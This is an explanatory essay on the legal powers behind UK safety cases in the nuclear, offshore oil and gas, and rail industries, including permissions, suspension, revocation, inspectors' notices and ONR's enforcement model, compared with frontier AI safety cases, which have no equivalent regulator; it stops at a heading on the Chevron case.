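# The legal powers behind UK safety cases, and what frontier AI has in their place

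## Safety cases, duty holders and regulators

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or operation is safe enough in a stated context. In Britain, companies that run nuclear sites and offshore oil and gas installations must write one, and railway companies must give their regulator a comparable account of how they control risk. To enforce these requirements, a regulator can refuse to let the activity begin, stop it later, and prosecute the company. Researchers, governments and AI companies have since taken up the safety case as a tool for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models), often citing these industries as precedents. No UK body holds such powers over the companies that train the models, so it matters how much of a safety case's value comes from the argument and how much from the law behind it.

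The nuclear and frontier AI fields define a safety case almost identically. *Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) 2026 guide for its inspectors, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same words and breaks the definition into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In that paper, the argument distinguishes a safety case from a folder of test results or a checklist of good practice. Whoever writes the case has to explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable, and the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

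### The four parts, on an imaginary platform

Suppose a company wants to produce gas from a floating platform in the North Sea. The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015 (the "2015 offshore regulations") set out what its safety case must contain. They list the required particulars without using the four labels, but the particulars are fairly easy to sort under them.

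The scope is limited to this platform, at this location, producing gas from these wells. If the company moves the platform to another field to work there, the move counts as a material change, and the company must revise the case and get the regulator to accept the revision. The objective is to control the risk of a major accident to the standard that safety law sets. Major accidents include a fire, explosion or loss of well control that kills or seriously injures someone, or that had a significant potential to do so.

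The company might argue as follows. It has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, including a gas leak that ignites. It has worked out how likely such a leak is and what it would do to the people on board. Gas detectors, shutdown valves and fire-fighting equipment keep that risk down, and its management system is good enough to keep the equipment in order and the contractors under control. If all of this is true, and something similar holds for every other hazard, the platform meets the objective. A critic can challenge any of these claims, for example by arguing that the company missed a hazard or put the detectors in the wrong place.

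Much of the evidence comes from a "verifier", an independent and competent person who examines and tests equipment that could cause a major accident if it failed or that is meant to prevent one. The company must record any reservations the verifier expresses about the testing scheme. It must consider these and the verifier's reports, then send a statement with the safety case that its record of critical equipment and its maintenance scheme are suitable. A certificate showing that a gas detector works is evidence, but it supports the case only if the company has explained why a working detector in that spot makes an explosion unlikely enough.

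### Document, duty and power

People often use "safety case" loosely to mean the whole arrangement between a company and its regulator. That arrangement includes a document, the company's duty to control the risk, and the regulator's power to act if the document is inadequate or the duty is not met. The 2015 offshore regulations set out these three parts separately, which makes them easy to tell apart.

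Under regulations 16 and 17, the duty holder (the operator of a production platform, or the owner of another kind of installation) writes the safety case and sends it to the regulator for acceptance. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety offshore, explained in its guidance on the previous regulations, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, that acceptance is a matter of professional judgement and means that HSE has found a reasoned case in the document, not that the installation is safe. A nuclear site may name one of its staff the "safety case owner", but according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the legal responsibility for producing an adequate case stays with the duty holder.

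Regulations 28 and 29 set out the duty. A duty holder must follow the procedures described in its accepted case. If its own activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, it must also reduce that risk as low as is reasonably practicable, suspending the activity if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours of taking the measures. It must do this even if the case gives no instructions and no inspector has ordered it to act. A duty holder on trial for departing from its procedures has a defence if it can prove that following them was not in the best interests of people's health and safety and that it had too little time to revise the case.

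Sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (the 1974 Act) also impose a wider duty on employers to protect their workers and other people so far as is reasonably practicable. A duty holder decides what is reasonably practicable by weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only where these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The duty holder must show the disproportion. The test comes from the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reproduces.

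Under regulations 25 and 26, the regulator may suspend a safety case it has accepted, prohibit operation, or direct a duty holder to revise its case. Each power has its own legal test.

A legal duty, a safety case and a regulator's power to shut down an operation can each exist without the others. Most employers owe the duty under the 1974 Act and never write a safety case. ONR assesses developing safety cases for new reactor designs before anyone holds a licence to operate one, when there is no licensed reactor to shut down. A company that voluntarily writes a safety case for its AI model has the document, plus whatever duties the general law places on it.

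### The three industries and their law

Ministers make regulations under Acts of Parliament, and these regulations are also law. For example, the Secretary of State made the 2015 offshore regulations partly under section 15 of the 1974 Act. In the nuclear industry, a licence adds conditions that bind one company at one site. Regulators' guidance explains how inspectors form their judgements, but it is not law. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes the 1974 Act as the principal health and safety legislation, and the Act applies in all three industries alongside their own rules.

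| Industry | Regulator | Main law besides the 1974 Act | Permission the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Nuclear Installations Act 1965; Energy Act 2013 | Nuclear site licence |
| Offshore oil and gas | Health and Safety Executive (HSE), jointly with the Secretary of State | 2015 offshore regulations | Acceptance of the safety case |
| Rail | Office of Rail and Road (ORR) | 2006 rail safety regulations | Safety certificate (train operators) or safety authorisation (infrastructure managers) |

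In the nuclear industry, the Energy Act 2013 established the regulator and the 1965 Act created the licence. ONR's *Legal framework and regulations* states that a site cannot have a nuclear plant unless the user holds a licence from ONR, and that only a corporate body can hold one. The safety case requirements are in the licence conditions. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, while conditions 14 and 15 require arrangements for producing safety cases and reviewing them periodically. Most conditions set a goal and leave the method to the duty holder, according to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* on condition 14. This is the usual approach in British safety law, where the company chooses how to make the activity safe and then has to justify the choice.

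Nuclear regulation is also being reformed. A government taskforce reported in November 2025 that the system had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted and that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, as ONR recounts in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, including a new commission. The commission needs legislation, and until that legislation passes, ONR is the interim lead regulator for nuclear fission. Ministers expect to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*.

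ONR has already replaced its two older guides on safety cases with the single one quoted above. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR said it wanted safety cases to go back to being practical documents that duty holders use to run their sites, "rather than documents produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". A similar regime for AI could have the same problem. A regulator's power to refuse permission gives a company a strong reason to write a safety case, but the company may write some of it for the regulator, with little use to its own engineers.

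The offshore regime came out of the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when an explosion and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry. HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* records that his central recommendation was for the operator or owner of every offshore installation to prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. The first regulations followed in 1992. The 2015 regulations now govern the territorial sea around Great Britain and the designated parts of the continental shelf beyond it, while the 2005 regulations still apply to waters inside the territorial sea's landward limit. Under the 2015 regulations, the regulator, or "competent authority", is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly for oil and gas. For carbon capture and offshore hydrogen, which later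 amendments added, it is HSE alone.

Railway law has moved away from the term "safety case". Regulations made in 2000 required railway safety cases, but under the 2006 rail safety regulations a train operator needs a safety certificate and an infrastructure manager, the company that runs the track and signals, needs a safety authorisation. To get either, the company describes its safety management system to ORR. The idea behind the older scheme is still used elsewhere. ONR's guide for inspectors cites Lord Cullen, who also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, for the view that such a regime should make people think as hard as possible about how to reduce risks.

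All of this is the law of Great Britain (England, Wales and Scotland). Northern Ireland has its own provisions and regulator, the Health and Safety Executive for Northern Ireland, and the 2015 offshore regulations expressly do not extend there.

### The comparison with frontier AI

People who write about AI governance often draw lessons from the nuclear industry. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so and found that they used the comparison to address four problems, which concerned domestic safety regulation, the early history of the technology, international security, and international institutions. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a nuclear weapon, and is harder to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a policy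 that worked in one field would fail in the other. That seems right, and it is relevant here because the most important difference may be in what the regulator is allowed to do, rather than in the technology.

Buhl and colleagues write that regulators in nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemicals, and rail use safety cases to judge whether a company has done enough about risk. They say a regulator in these industries must approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate a facility. This is a fair summary, but the details vary more than they imply. Offshore, acceptance of the safety case is itself the permission to operate, and a different authority handles petroleum licences. At a nuclear site, the licensee must have an adequate safety case for as long as the licence lasts. The British rail law they cite dates from 2000, before the present system of certificates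 and authorisations.

The same paper also describes a much weaker arrangement for AI, in which regulators could require developers to submit safety cases when they deploy frontier models, without having "any formal powers to penalize or restrict deployment". The safety cases would inform the regulator. Buhl and colleagues present this as one option among several and the first step in a staged approach, and they do not claim that it matches the regime for oil platforms. But because both arrangements go by the same name, a reader could easily assume that under the weaker one, too, somebody will stop the activity if the argument is bad.

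Whether that expectation is justified depends on four kinds of power. First, the company may not start without the regulator's permission. Second, the regulator can suspend or revoke that permission. Third, an individual inspector can issue an improvement notice, which orders a company to remedy a breach by a set date, or a prohibition notice, which orders it to stop an activity that carries a risk of serious personal injury. Fourth, a court, not the regulator, decides criminal liability, and directors may be penalised as well as the company.

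A regulator can grant or withdraw permission only under a scheme written for the particular industry, because rules must first set out what the company has to submit and to whom. Notices and most of the offences come from the 1974 Act and are tied to its general duties, so they can apply to an employer that has never written a safety case, in an industry with no permissioning regime.

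## Permission to operate, and how it is suspended or revoked

Under a permissioning regime, the law bans everyone from running a certain kind of installation, and the ban lifts for a particular company only when the regulator is satisfied that the company has passed a legal test. This is easy to confuse with a filing duty, since both require the company to submit a document by a deadline. But a company that only has a filing duty can carry on even if the regulator never replies.

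The 2015 offshore regulations contain both, plus an arrangement somewhere in between, under which the company may go ahead unless the regulator objects.

| What the company sends | When | If the regulator never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of its five-yearly review of the safety case (reg. 23) | Within 28 days of finishing the review | The installation keeps operating |
| Notification of a well operation, such as drilling (reg. 21) | Usually at least 21 days before the work | The work may start |
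| Safety case for a production installation (reg. 17) | At least six months before operation | The installation may not operate |
| Safety case for a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig (reg. 18) | At least three months before the owner moves it into place | The owner may not move it there to operate |

The regulator can veto drilling, because the work must not start if it objects. But inspectors have about three weeks to read the notification and spot any problem, and if they are too busy, the drilling goes ahead. If the regulator is slow to decide on a safety case, by contrast, the company has to wait, and Regulation 17 sets no deadline for the decision.

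Buhl and colleagues describe a weaker arrangement for AI, in which developers submit safety cases to a regulator that has no power to restrict deployment. This arrangement belongs in the first row of the table.

### Offshore: acceptance, suspension and prohibition

Regulation 17 forbids the operator of a production installation to let it operate unless the operator has sent the regulator a safety case at least six months in advance and the regulator has accepted it. The regulator can agree to shorter notice. Operation starts when the operator first drills a well from the installation that could release petroleum from beneath the seabed, or first brings petroleum aboard through a pipeline or well, whichever is earlier.

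By that stage the company may have spent heavily on the platform, and a refusal would be painful for everyone. Regulation 15 makes this less likely by involving the regulator much earlier. The operator must notify the regulator of the design early enough to change it in response to anything the regulator raises within three months. The regulator must reply with comments for the operator to take into account in its safety case, or state that it has none.

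The regulator keeps its powers after it has accepted a safety case. Suppose the imaginary gas platform described earlier has been producing for three years when inspectors come to believe that its detectors would miss a leak in one corner of the deck. Under regulation 25, the regulator can direct the company to revise its safety case on any matter the regulator chooses to raise. It must explain why it thinks each revision is necessary and give the company at least 28 days to respond. The company then submits a new version with the changes marked, but it has no effect until the regulator accepts it.

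If the company has only added a paragraph defending the existing layout, the regulator will probably not accept the revision. It may then suspend the whole safety case, again explaining why, and the company must make sure that nobody operates the platform during the suspension. The regulator may lift the suspension once it is satisfied that doing so will not put the health and safety of the people affected at risk. Until then, the company must make any necessary changes to the case and provide any further information the regulator needs to decide.

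This power seems to have a small gap. Read literally, regulation 25(7) allows the regulator to suspend a safety case only when the company has submitted a directed revision and the regulator has not accepted it. A company that ignored the direction completely would commit an offence, because regulation 24 requires a duty holder to make directed revisions, but the regulator would have no express power to suspend the case on that ground. A court might well read the provision more broadly.

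The regulator might not need to rely on it, because regulation 26 gives it a faster and more direct power. If the regulator forms the opinion that the measures proposed in a safety case for preventing or limiting a major accident fall short of what safety law requires, it can notify the duty holder, who must then not start or continue operating the installation. No 28-day period applies, and the regulator does not have to give a direction first. It also does not have to show that an accident is imminent or that the duty holder has already broken the law. The prohibition ends when the regulator notifies the duty holder that it no longer holds that opinion.

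The slower procedure probably exists as well because a safety case can be wrong without the platform being dangerous. For example, a company might have changed how it supervises contractors and left the old description in the document. The regulator can direct a revision on "such matters" as it notifies, which would cover this. Its power to prohibit operation depends on the accident measures themselves being insufficient. A company that neglects its paperwork can still have its platform closed, but only after it has had a chance to correct the paperwork.

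A prohibition can also apply to more than one company. When two installations work together, for example a drilling rig alongside a platform, their duty holders must notify the regulator of the joint plan. If the regulator considers the plan's accident measures insufficient and notifies whoever sent it, none of the duty holders involved may operate their installations.

Neither regulation lets the regulator revoke its acceptance of a safety case. But suspension and prohibition can both last indefinitely, so the lack of a revocation power may make little difference to a company that cannot produce gas. Regulation 6 applies when the problem is the operator rather than the platform. If the regulator determines that an operator no longer has the capacity to meet the requirements of safety law, it must immediately inform the separate authority that handles petroleum extraction licences.

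Regulation 37 lets a company appeal to the Secretary of State against almost any of these decisions, including a refusal to accept a safety case, a direction to revise one, a suspension, a refusal to lift a suspension and an opinion that leads to prohibition. This is slightly odd for oil and gas (though not for carbon storage or hydrogen), because the Secretary of State is half of the regulator and so shared in the original decision.

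The regulator's decision stays in force until the appeal ends, which probably matters more than who hears the appeal. The company loses production while it argues, so the quickest way back to work will often be to fix the problem. If an appeal put the decision on hold, a company with a weak argument could gain months of production by lodging one.

### Nuclear: the licence and its conditions

Section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* (the 1965 Act) bans anyone from using a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor without a nuclear site licence in force for that site. The ban also covers other installations that ministers prescribe, such as plants that process or store nuclear fuel. Breaking it is an offence. It does not apply to reactors that power ships or other means of transport or, since September 2024, to fusion plants.

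The ban covers installing a reactor as well as operating one, so it takes effect earlier in a project than the offshore ban does. *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR's guide for applicants, treats installation as starting with the first construction work that matters for nuclear safety, typically pouring structural concrete for the part of the plant where the reactor will sit.

ONR can grant the licence well before that, without waiting for a finished safety case. It may do so when it is satisfied that the applicant has the organisation and arrangements to manage nuclear safety and comply with the licence. The applicant also needs an adequate report showing that the site is suitable for the installation. The pre-construction safety report, which justifies starting safety-related construction, can come later. ONR prefers to grant licences early, partly because the company then has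 to develop the rest of its safety case under arrangements that the licence controls.

A company may therefore get a licence for a new nuclear site before the regulator approves its safety case, rather than afterwards, as is usually assumed. If ONR so specifies, the licence conditions then require the company to return with a fuller safety case and get permission before it starts safety-related construction.

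Under section 4 of the 1965 Act, ONR must attach to each licence whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable in the interests of safety. It can add, vary or remove conditions at any time. It must consider representations from trade unions and other organisations that represent people with duties on the site. It must also consult the environmental regulator if a condition affects radioactive waste. The ONR *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists 36 standard conditions.

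Safety cases get their legal force from condition 23 of the licence, because breaching a condition is an offence under section 4(10). A licensee that runs a safety-related operation without an adequate case therefore commits an offence, even if nothing goes wrong and no inspector has told it to stop. So does any individual with duties on the site who committed the breach. Section 4 itself does not mention safety cases, and ONR can change what the conditions require of them without new legislation.

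The conditions let ONR intervene while leaving the licence in place. In its enforcement policy statement, ONR (2020) lists six "primary powers" under the licence: consent, approval, direction, notification, specification and agreement. The Chief Nuclear Inspector delegates these powers to appropriate inspectors, who can use them to withhold permission for an activity, prevent the company from changing its arrangements on its own, or direct it to stop an operation. According to the same statement, there is no hierarchy among ONR's enforcement powers, which suggests that ONR does not have to try the milder ones first.

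Under section 5, ONR may revoke a licence "at any time" after consulting the environmental regulator. The revocation subsection sets out no grounds for doing so and gives the company no period in which to improve. General public law still limits this power. In 39 Essex Chambers' seminar on the nuclear reforms, *Shaking up Britain's Nuclear Sector* (2026), a barrister reminded nuclear regulators that they must take account of all relevant considerations and exercise their discretion rationally. A company that lost its licence for no good reason could presumably ask a court to review the decision, but it could not rely on a statutory test like the offshore ones.

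Under the Act as Parliament passed it in 1965, "the Minister" could revoke a licence at any time. ONR, which is independent of ministers in its regulatory decisions, now holds that power for sites in Great Britain. This makes some difference to whether anyone would use it, since a minister also has to worry about maintaining the electricity supply.

The power's record as a sanction is harder to judge because revocation is also an ordinary administrative step at the end of a site's life. A list of revoked licences would therefore not show how often, if ever, a regulator has taken a licence away from an operator because it was unsafe. ONR's *The Delicensing Process for Existing Licensed Nuclear Sites* describes how a site leaves the licensing system under section 5 and includes a template for the revocation document. The 2026 guide for applicants also covers revocation under delicensing.

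The current reforms have not changed these powers so far. The 1965 Act, as in force in May 2026, still requires a licence and includes the powers to attach conditions and to revoke. None of the taskforce recommendations that 39 Essex Chambers set out that month would remove them. The reforms would, however, affect who makes the biggest decisions. The planned Commission for Nuclear Regulation would have five members: the Chief Nuclear Inspector, two deputies and two independent members. It would hold its powers alongside the existing regulators and step in only on significant, novel or contentious matters. Revoking a power station's licence would surely be contentious, so the commission might well decide it, possibly after a public hearing.

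The barristers gave summer 2028 as the government's date for a fully working commission, and the end of 2028 for merging ONR with the defence nuclear regulator. Both are later than the end of 2027, when ministers expected to complete the reforms, perhaps because the 2027 date covers only part of the programme. In April 2026, ONR warned applicants that the reforms may significantly change the regulation of new nuclear projects, and said it would revise its licensing process as they take effect.

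### Rail: from safety cases to certificates

Ministers replaced the 2000 safety case scheme in 2006, when they put the EU's Railway Safety Directive into British law. The Department for Transport's 2016 *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* described the old scheme as detailed and the new requirement as similar, and classed the change as deregulation.

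A company must now have a safety management system, meaning the organisation and arrangements it uses to run its operation safely. It has to show ORR that this system meets the legal requirements, whereas a safety case would have argued that the operation was safe enough. This still involves some argument from evidence, but the emphasis is now on how the company manages safety.

It is unclear whether anything was lost in the move away from safety cases. An independent evaluation commissioned by ORR concluded in 2010 that the regulations had met, or were on the way to meeting, most of their objectives. In a 2015 survey for the government's review, 71% of 56 respondents agreed that the regulations were working well. Most respondents seem to have been companies governed by the regulations, so the survey is better evidence that the industry accepts the system than that the system identifies hazards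 as well as safety cases did.

The 2006 rail safety regulations (the *Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*) set out the permission that train operators need. ORR publishes an unofficial consolidated text. Under regulation 3, nobody may operate a train on the main line without maintaining a safety management system and holding a current safety certificate for that operation. An infrastructure manager must not let a train operator use its track unless the operator has a certificate. Tramways, and other systems away from the main line that never exceed 40 kilometres per hour, need the management system but no certificate. In 2016 this exempted more than 250 heritage, museum and tourist lines from certification.

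ORR has four months to grant or refuse an application and must give reasons either way. If it asks for more information, the four months start when it has received all of it. A certificate or authorisation lasts five years at most. Before making a substantial change to its operation, the holder must apply for an amendment and wait for ORR to grant it.

ORR can also direct a holder to apply for an amendment, giving it at least 28 days to do so. This power is much narrower than the offshore power to direct revisions, because regulation 14 lets ORR use it only when safety law has substantially changed. An inspector who thinks that part of a company's safety management system is poor has to use some other power.

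Under regulations 15 and 16, ORR "shall" revoke a certificate or authorisation if it is satisfied that the holder no longer meets the conditions and that a significant risk arises as a result. A company that let its records lapse without endangering anyone would no longer meet its conditions, but ORR could not revoke its permission on that ground. When both parts of the test are met, ORR has no discretion on paper to let the company continue, though in practice much depends on what it considers significant. A train operator can also lose its certificate if it does not run the intended service at all during the first year.

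Before revoking, ORR must give the holder its reasons and at least 28 days to make representations, in writing or in person. Under regulation 17, other affected parties also get 28 days. For a train operator's certificate, these are the infrastructure managers whose track the operator uses, recognised trade unions and passenger bodies. ORR must consider all these representations. Regulation 27 covers appeals.

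This procedure is fair to the company, but it makes revocation too slow to deal with a train that is dangerous now. Regulations 14 to 17 also give ORR no power to suspend a certificate while it decides. To stop something immediately, ORR needs a prohibition notice under the 1974 Act, which does not depend on the certificate.

### Whether a regulator would really revoke

A threat to close an oil platform is fairly easy to believe. The operator and the Treasury would lose money, but the country has other platforms and can buy gas from abroad. The threat is harder to believe when the company supplies a large part of a region's electricity or runs the track under almost every train in the country.

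If ONR lost confidence in the operator of a nuclear power station and revoked its licence, it would be unlawful to run the reactor, but the fuel would still need looking after. Under the 1965 Act, the former licensee remains responsible for the site for a period after revocation, and ONR can direct it to prevent or give warning of any risk of injury or damage from radiation. This seems a weaker form of control than the licence, because the licence conditions presumably end on revocation. Licences are not transferable, so a new operator would have to apply for its own and show that it had an adequate organisation.

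Revoking a bad nuclear operator's licence would be a poor response even if the lost electricity didn't matter, because a direction to cease operations achieves most of what ONR would want. The reactor shuts down, but the licensee keeps its staff and its duties, and all of the licence conditions still apply. The grid loses the power only for as long as the direction lasts. EDF Energy runs Hartlepool, Heysham, Torness and Sizewell B, and ONR can direct one of them to stop without stopping the rest, while stopping all four at once would be much harder to contemplate.

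ONR's enforcement policy statement defines proportionality by the seriousness of a breach and the avoidable risk it creates. The definition does not include the electricity a station generates, and the policy contains no instruction to be more lenient with an important supplier. Someone at ONR has probably considered the grid when deciding whether to shut down a reactor, but an inspector who wanted to leave one running would have to justify it on safety grounds.

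Revocation is a more believable threat to a passenger train operator than it first appears, because another operator can take over its services. The 2006 rail safety regulations provide for an "operator of last resort", which the Secretary of State appoints to run services under the Railways Act 1993. ORR can issue this operator a certificate without notifying the other affected parties as it normally would, which saves a step when time is short. Passengers may notice little more than a change of name on the trains, since much of the staff and rolling stock could carry over.

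Network Rail, one of the holders the Department for Transport listed in 2016, is a much harder case. It runs the track and signals of most of the national network. Without an authorisation, an infrastructure manager may not use its infrastructure for trains or let anyone else do so. If ORR revoked Network Rail's authorisation, every train operator on that network would have to stop, however good its own safety record. The definition of an operator of last resort looks wide enough to include an infrastructure manager, but a substitute would presumably need the same signallers, control rooms and maintenance crews, and might inherit the old organisation's problems with them.

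It is therefore hard to imagine ORR revoking such an authorisation, even though the regulations would require it to if the two-part test were met. The obligation could even give officials a reason to describe a problem as something other than a "significant risk", because that finding would legally require closing the network.

ORR's lesser powers are more useful here. Prohibition and improvement notices can target a particular piece of equipment or practice. ORR can also refuse to amend an authorisation, which blocks a substantial change to the infrastructure while existing services continue. The five-year limit helps too, because the company has to come back for a new permission. According to the Department for Transport, ORR may issue certificates for less than five years case by case. A company on a one-year certificate would have to satisfy ORR again soon, while its trains kept running.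 An accepted offshore safety case has no comparable expiry date, but it must be reviewed at least every five years.

Regulators are also in a stronger position before an activity starts, when nobody depends on it yet. ONR can refuse to let a company pour concrete much more easily than it can shut down a station that supplies a million homes. Rail is a partial exception, because a new train operator often takes over a service that passengers already use. Under the franchising system that the Department for Transport described in 2016, ORR reviewed the application only after the government had picked a winning bidder, and the handover date was unlikely to move. Refusing at that point would have left the government looking for another operator at short notice, so it would have been almost as hard as revoking a certificate already in use.

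The power to revoke permission can still be useful. A company might take an inspector's advice more seriously because a notice could follow, and take the notice more seriously because it could eventually lose its permission. The same 2016 review reported that in most circumstances ORR secured compliance without using formal enforcement tools. That is consistent with the severe powers working mainly as a threat, but equally consistent with most railway companies wanting to run safe trains anyway and welcoming the advice. The review provides no way to distinguish between the two explanations.

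## Improvement and prohibition notices

An inspector who finds a dangerous staircase on an oil platform can act without waiting for the regulator to reconsider the company's permission to operate. Sections 21 to 24 of the 1974 Act let the inspector order whoever is responsible to remedy a breach (an improvement notice) or to stop a dangerous activity (a prohibition notice). Failing to comply with either notice is an offence.

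Individual inspectors hold these powers. Section 19 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets each enforcing authority appoint suitably qualified people as inspectors, using a written document that lists the powers each of them may use. Inspectors must produce the document if asked, and can act only within their own authority's field. HSE is the default enforcing authority, but the law gives some fields to local authorities or to other bodies such as ORR. For example, an ORR inspector who noticed a dangerous machine in a factory next to the railway could report it but could not serve a notice.

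### What the inspector must believe

Under section 21, an inspector may serve an improvement notice only if, in the inspector's opinion, someone is breaking safety law, or has broken it in circumstances that make it likely the breach will continue or recur. The notice must state this opinion, identify the legal provision, give reasons and set a deadline. The deadline cannot fall before the appeal period ends, so the recipient has at least 21 days.

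Under section 22, an inspector may serve a prohibition notice if they are of the opinion that an activity covered by safety law involves a risk of serious personal injury, or will involve one if it goes ahead. No injury or breach of the law need have occurred, and the activity need not have started. The notice must specify what creates the risk and prohibit the activity until someone has fixed the problem. If the inspector also thinks there is a breach, the notice must identify the provision and explain why they think so.

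A prohibition notice can take effect immediately or after a stated period. HSE's *Types of notice*, a guide for inspectors, recommends a delay where stopping at once would create new risks, for example by interrupting a process mid-cycle. The guide also treats long-term damage to health as a serious injury where each exposure adds to the harm, so the power isn't limited to sudden accidents.

Section 23 lets the inspector include directions in a notice on how to fix the problem, or offer a choice of methods, but does not require either. An inspector can withdraw an improvement notice before its deadline, and can extend the deadline if no appeal is pending. The same applies to a prohibition notice that has not yet taken effect. The Act has no procedure for withdrawing an immediate prohibition notice, and this omission was important in the Supreme Court.

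The recipient of a notice can appeal to an employment tribunal, which also hears unfair dismissal claims. The tribunal can cancel the notice or affirm it, with or without changes.

| | Improvement notice | Prohibition notice |
|---|---|---|
| Does it require a breach of the law? | Yes | No |
| When can it first bite? | At the deadline, at least 21 days away | Immediately |
| What does an appeal do? | Suspends the notice until the appeal ends | Nothing, unless the tribunal agrees to suspend the notice |
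| Can an inspector withdraw it? | Yes, before the deadline | Only if it is deferred, and before it takes effect |

An improvement notice is weaker than the offshore powers over safety cases because a company can delay complying by appealing. Parliament presumably accepted this because an inspector who thinks the danger is serious can also serve a prohibition notice.

### The nuclear versions

Schedule 8 to the *Energy Act 2013* lets ONR's inspectors issue the same two notices, with nearly the same wording and the same route of appeal. Like the 1974 Act, the 2013 Act limits each inspector to the powers listed in their appointment.

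The main difference is what an inspector can treat as a breach. Schedule 8 covers the conditions of a nuclear site licence as well as legislation, so an inspector can serve an improvement notice on a licensee that has broken a condition. For example, an inspector could enforce condition 23 with a notice that makes a licensee fix a bad safety case by a set date, without changing the licence.

ONR also regulates ordinary workplace safety on nuclear sites, and its inspectors can serve notices under the 1974 Act too. In practice they choose the Act that fits the breach. Neither Act lets them serve a binding notice on a Crown body, such as a government department, so ONR can only send it a non-statutory version.

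### A good safety case on a dangerous platform

Suppose an inspector visits the imaginary gas platform from earlier and finds contractors welding beside the gas pipework. Someone has switched off the nearest gas detectors because welding fumes keep triggering them. The platform's safety case forbids this and describes a good way to do the job.

The powers over the safety case don't help much here. The regulator could direct the company to revise the document, but nothing in it needs revising. The power to prohibit operation under regulation 26 doesn't fit either, because the accident measures in the case would be sufficient if the company followed them.

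The inspector can serve a prohibition notice on site, on whoever controls the welding, which may be the contractor rather than the platform's operator. The welding must then stop until the detectors are back on, but the rest of the platform can probably keep producing. If the inspector thinks the operator will let this happen again, he or she can then serve an improvement notice, because regulation 28 requires the operator to follow the procedures in its accepted safety case.

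An improvement notice might also help with the small gap in regulation 25. If a company ignored a direction to revise its case, an inspector could presumably serve an improvement notice for the breach of regulation 24 and set a deadline.

Notices are poorly suited to some of the hazards that safety cases exist for. An inspector can see corrosion, a missing guard or a disabled detector, but will find it much harder to see that a platform's designers underestimated the chance of a once-in-ten-thousand-years explosion. To find that kind of mistake, somebody has to read the argument and check the calculations, and if the company has never had to write them down, the inspector may have nothing to check.

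### Advice, a notice or prosecution

ONR's *Enforcement* (2024) sets out the Enforcement Management Model, the procedure inspectors follow to apply the proportionality principle in ONR's enforcement policy. HSE has its own model, and ONR intends the two to give comparable results on ordinary workplace safety.

Inspectors deal with immediate danger first, largely outside the model. The inspector should try persuasion and, if that fails, try to reach a manager or specialist for advice before using legal powers. An inspector who does use them will most likely issue a prohibition notice, though ONR can also use licence condition 31 to direct a licensee to shut down a plant or process.

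For everything else, the inspector first rates the risk by combining the harm that the breach did or could do (minor, significant or serious) with the state of the company's precautions (broadly satisfactory, weakened or absent). Serious potential harm with no adequate precautions is rated extreme, and the same harm with weakened precautions is rated substantial. If the precautions are broadly satisfactory, the rating is nominal however bad an accident could be, because otherwise every reactor would permanently be rated extreme.

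The inspector then rates how clearly the company had been told what to do. A "defined" standard is a minimum set by legislation or an approved code of practice. An "established" standard comes from well-known sources such as British Standards or ONR's published principles. An "interpretative" standard is not generally published, and shows what a broad legal duty requires. The two ratings together give a baseline.

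| Risk | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Notice or direction; consider prosecution | Notice or direction; consider prosecution | Notice or direction |
| Substantial | Notice or direction | Enforcement letter | Enforcement letter |
| Moderate | Enforcement letter | Advice | Advice |
| Nominal | Advice | No action | No action |

An enforcement letter identifies the breach and when ONR expects the company to fix it. Ignoring the letter is not itself an offence, but the company can then expect stronger enforcement. The inspector may also go above the baseline because of the company's record, or adjust it for wider strategic reasons. ONR says the model supports judgement and does not replace it. If the final decision is milder than the baseline, ONR by default summons a senior manager to a "holding to account" meeting to explain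 why the problem will not recur.

A company can be prosecuted as well as served with a notice, or prosecuted without warning. ONR normally expects to prosecute when a breach has caused a death, or when a company has shown reckless disregard for safety, deceived ONR about a significant risk, or failed to comply with a notice. In Scotland, ONR can only recommend prosecution, and the public prosecutor decides. Notices and letters can also be used in court.

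The model sets surprisingly mild enforcement for safety case failings. It has a separate table for administrative failings that do not themselves create a risk. In that table, the baseline for failing to submit a safety case is a notice or direction if the standard is defined, and an enforcement letter if it is merely established. The baseline for submitting an inadequate case is an enforcement letter under both kinds of standard. An inspector who thought the inadequate case left a real danger uncontrolled would use the main table instead, and might well issue a notice.

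This is less odd given that the model leaves out decisions about permission. ONR reasons that a company waiting for permission has not started the activity, so its proposal cannot yet have created any actual risk. ONR's strongest response to a bad safety case for a new activity is therefore to withhold permission. If a regulator followed a similar model and could serve notices but had no permission to withhold, it would often respond to a bad safety case by sending a letter.

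### Chevron: what if the inspector was wrong?

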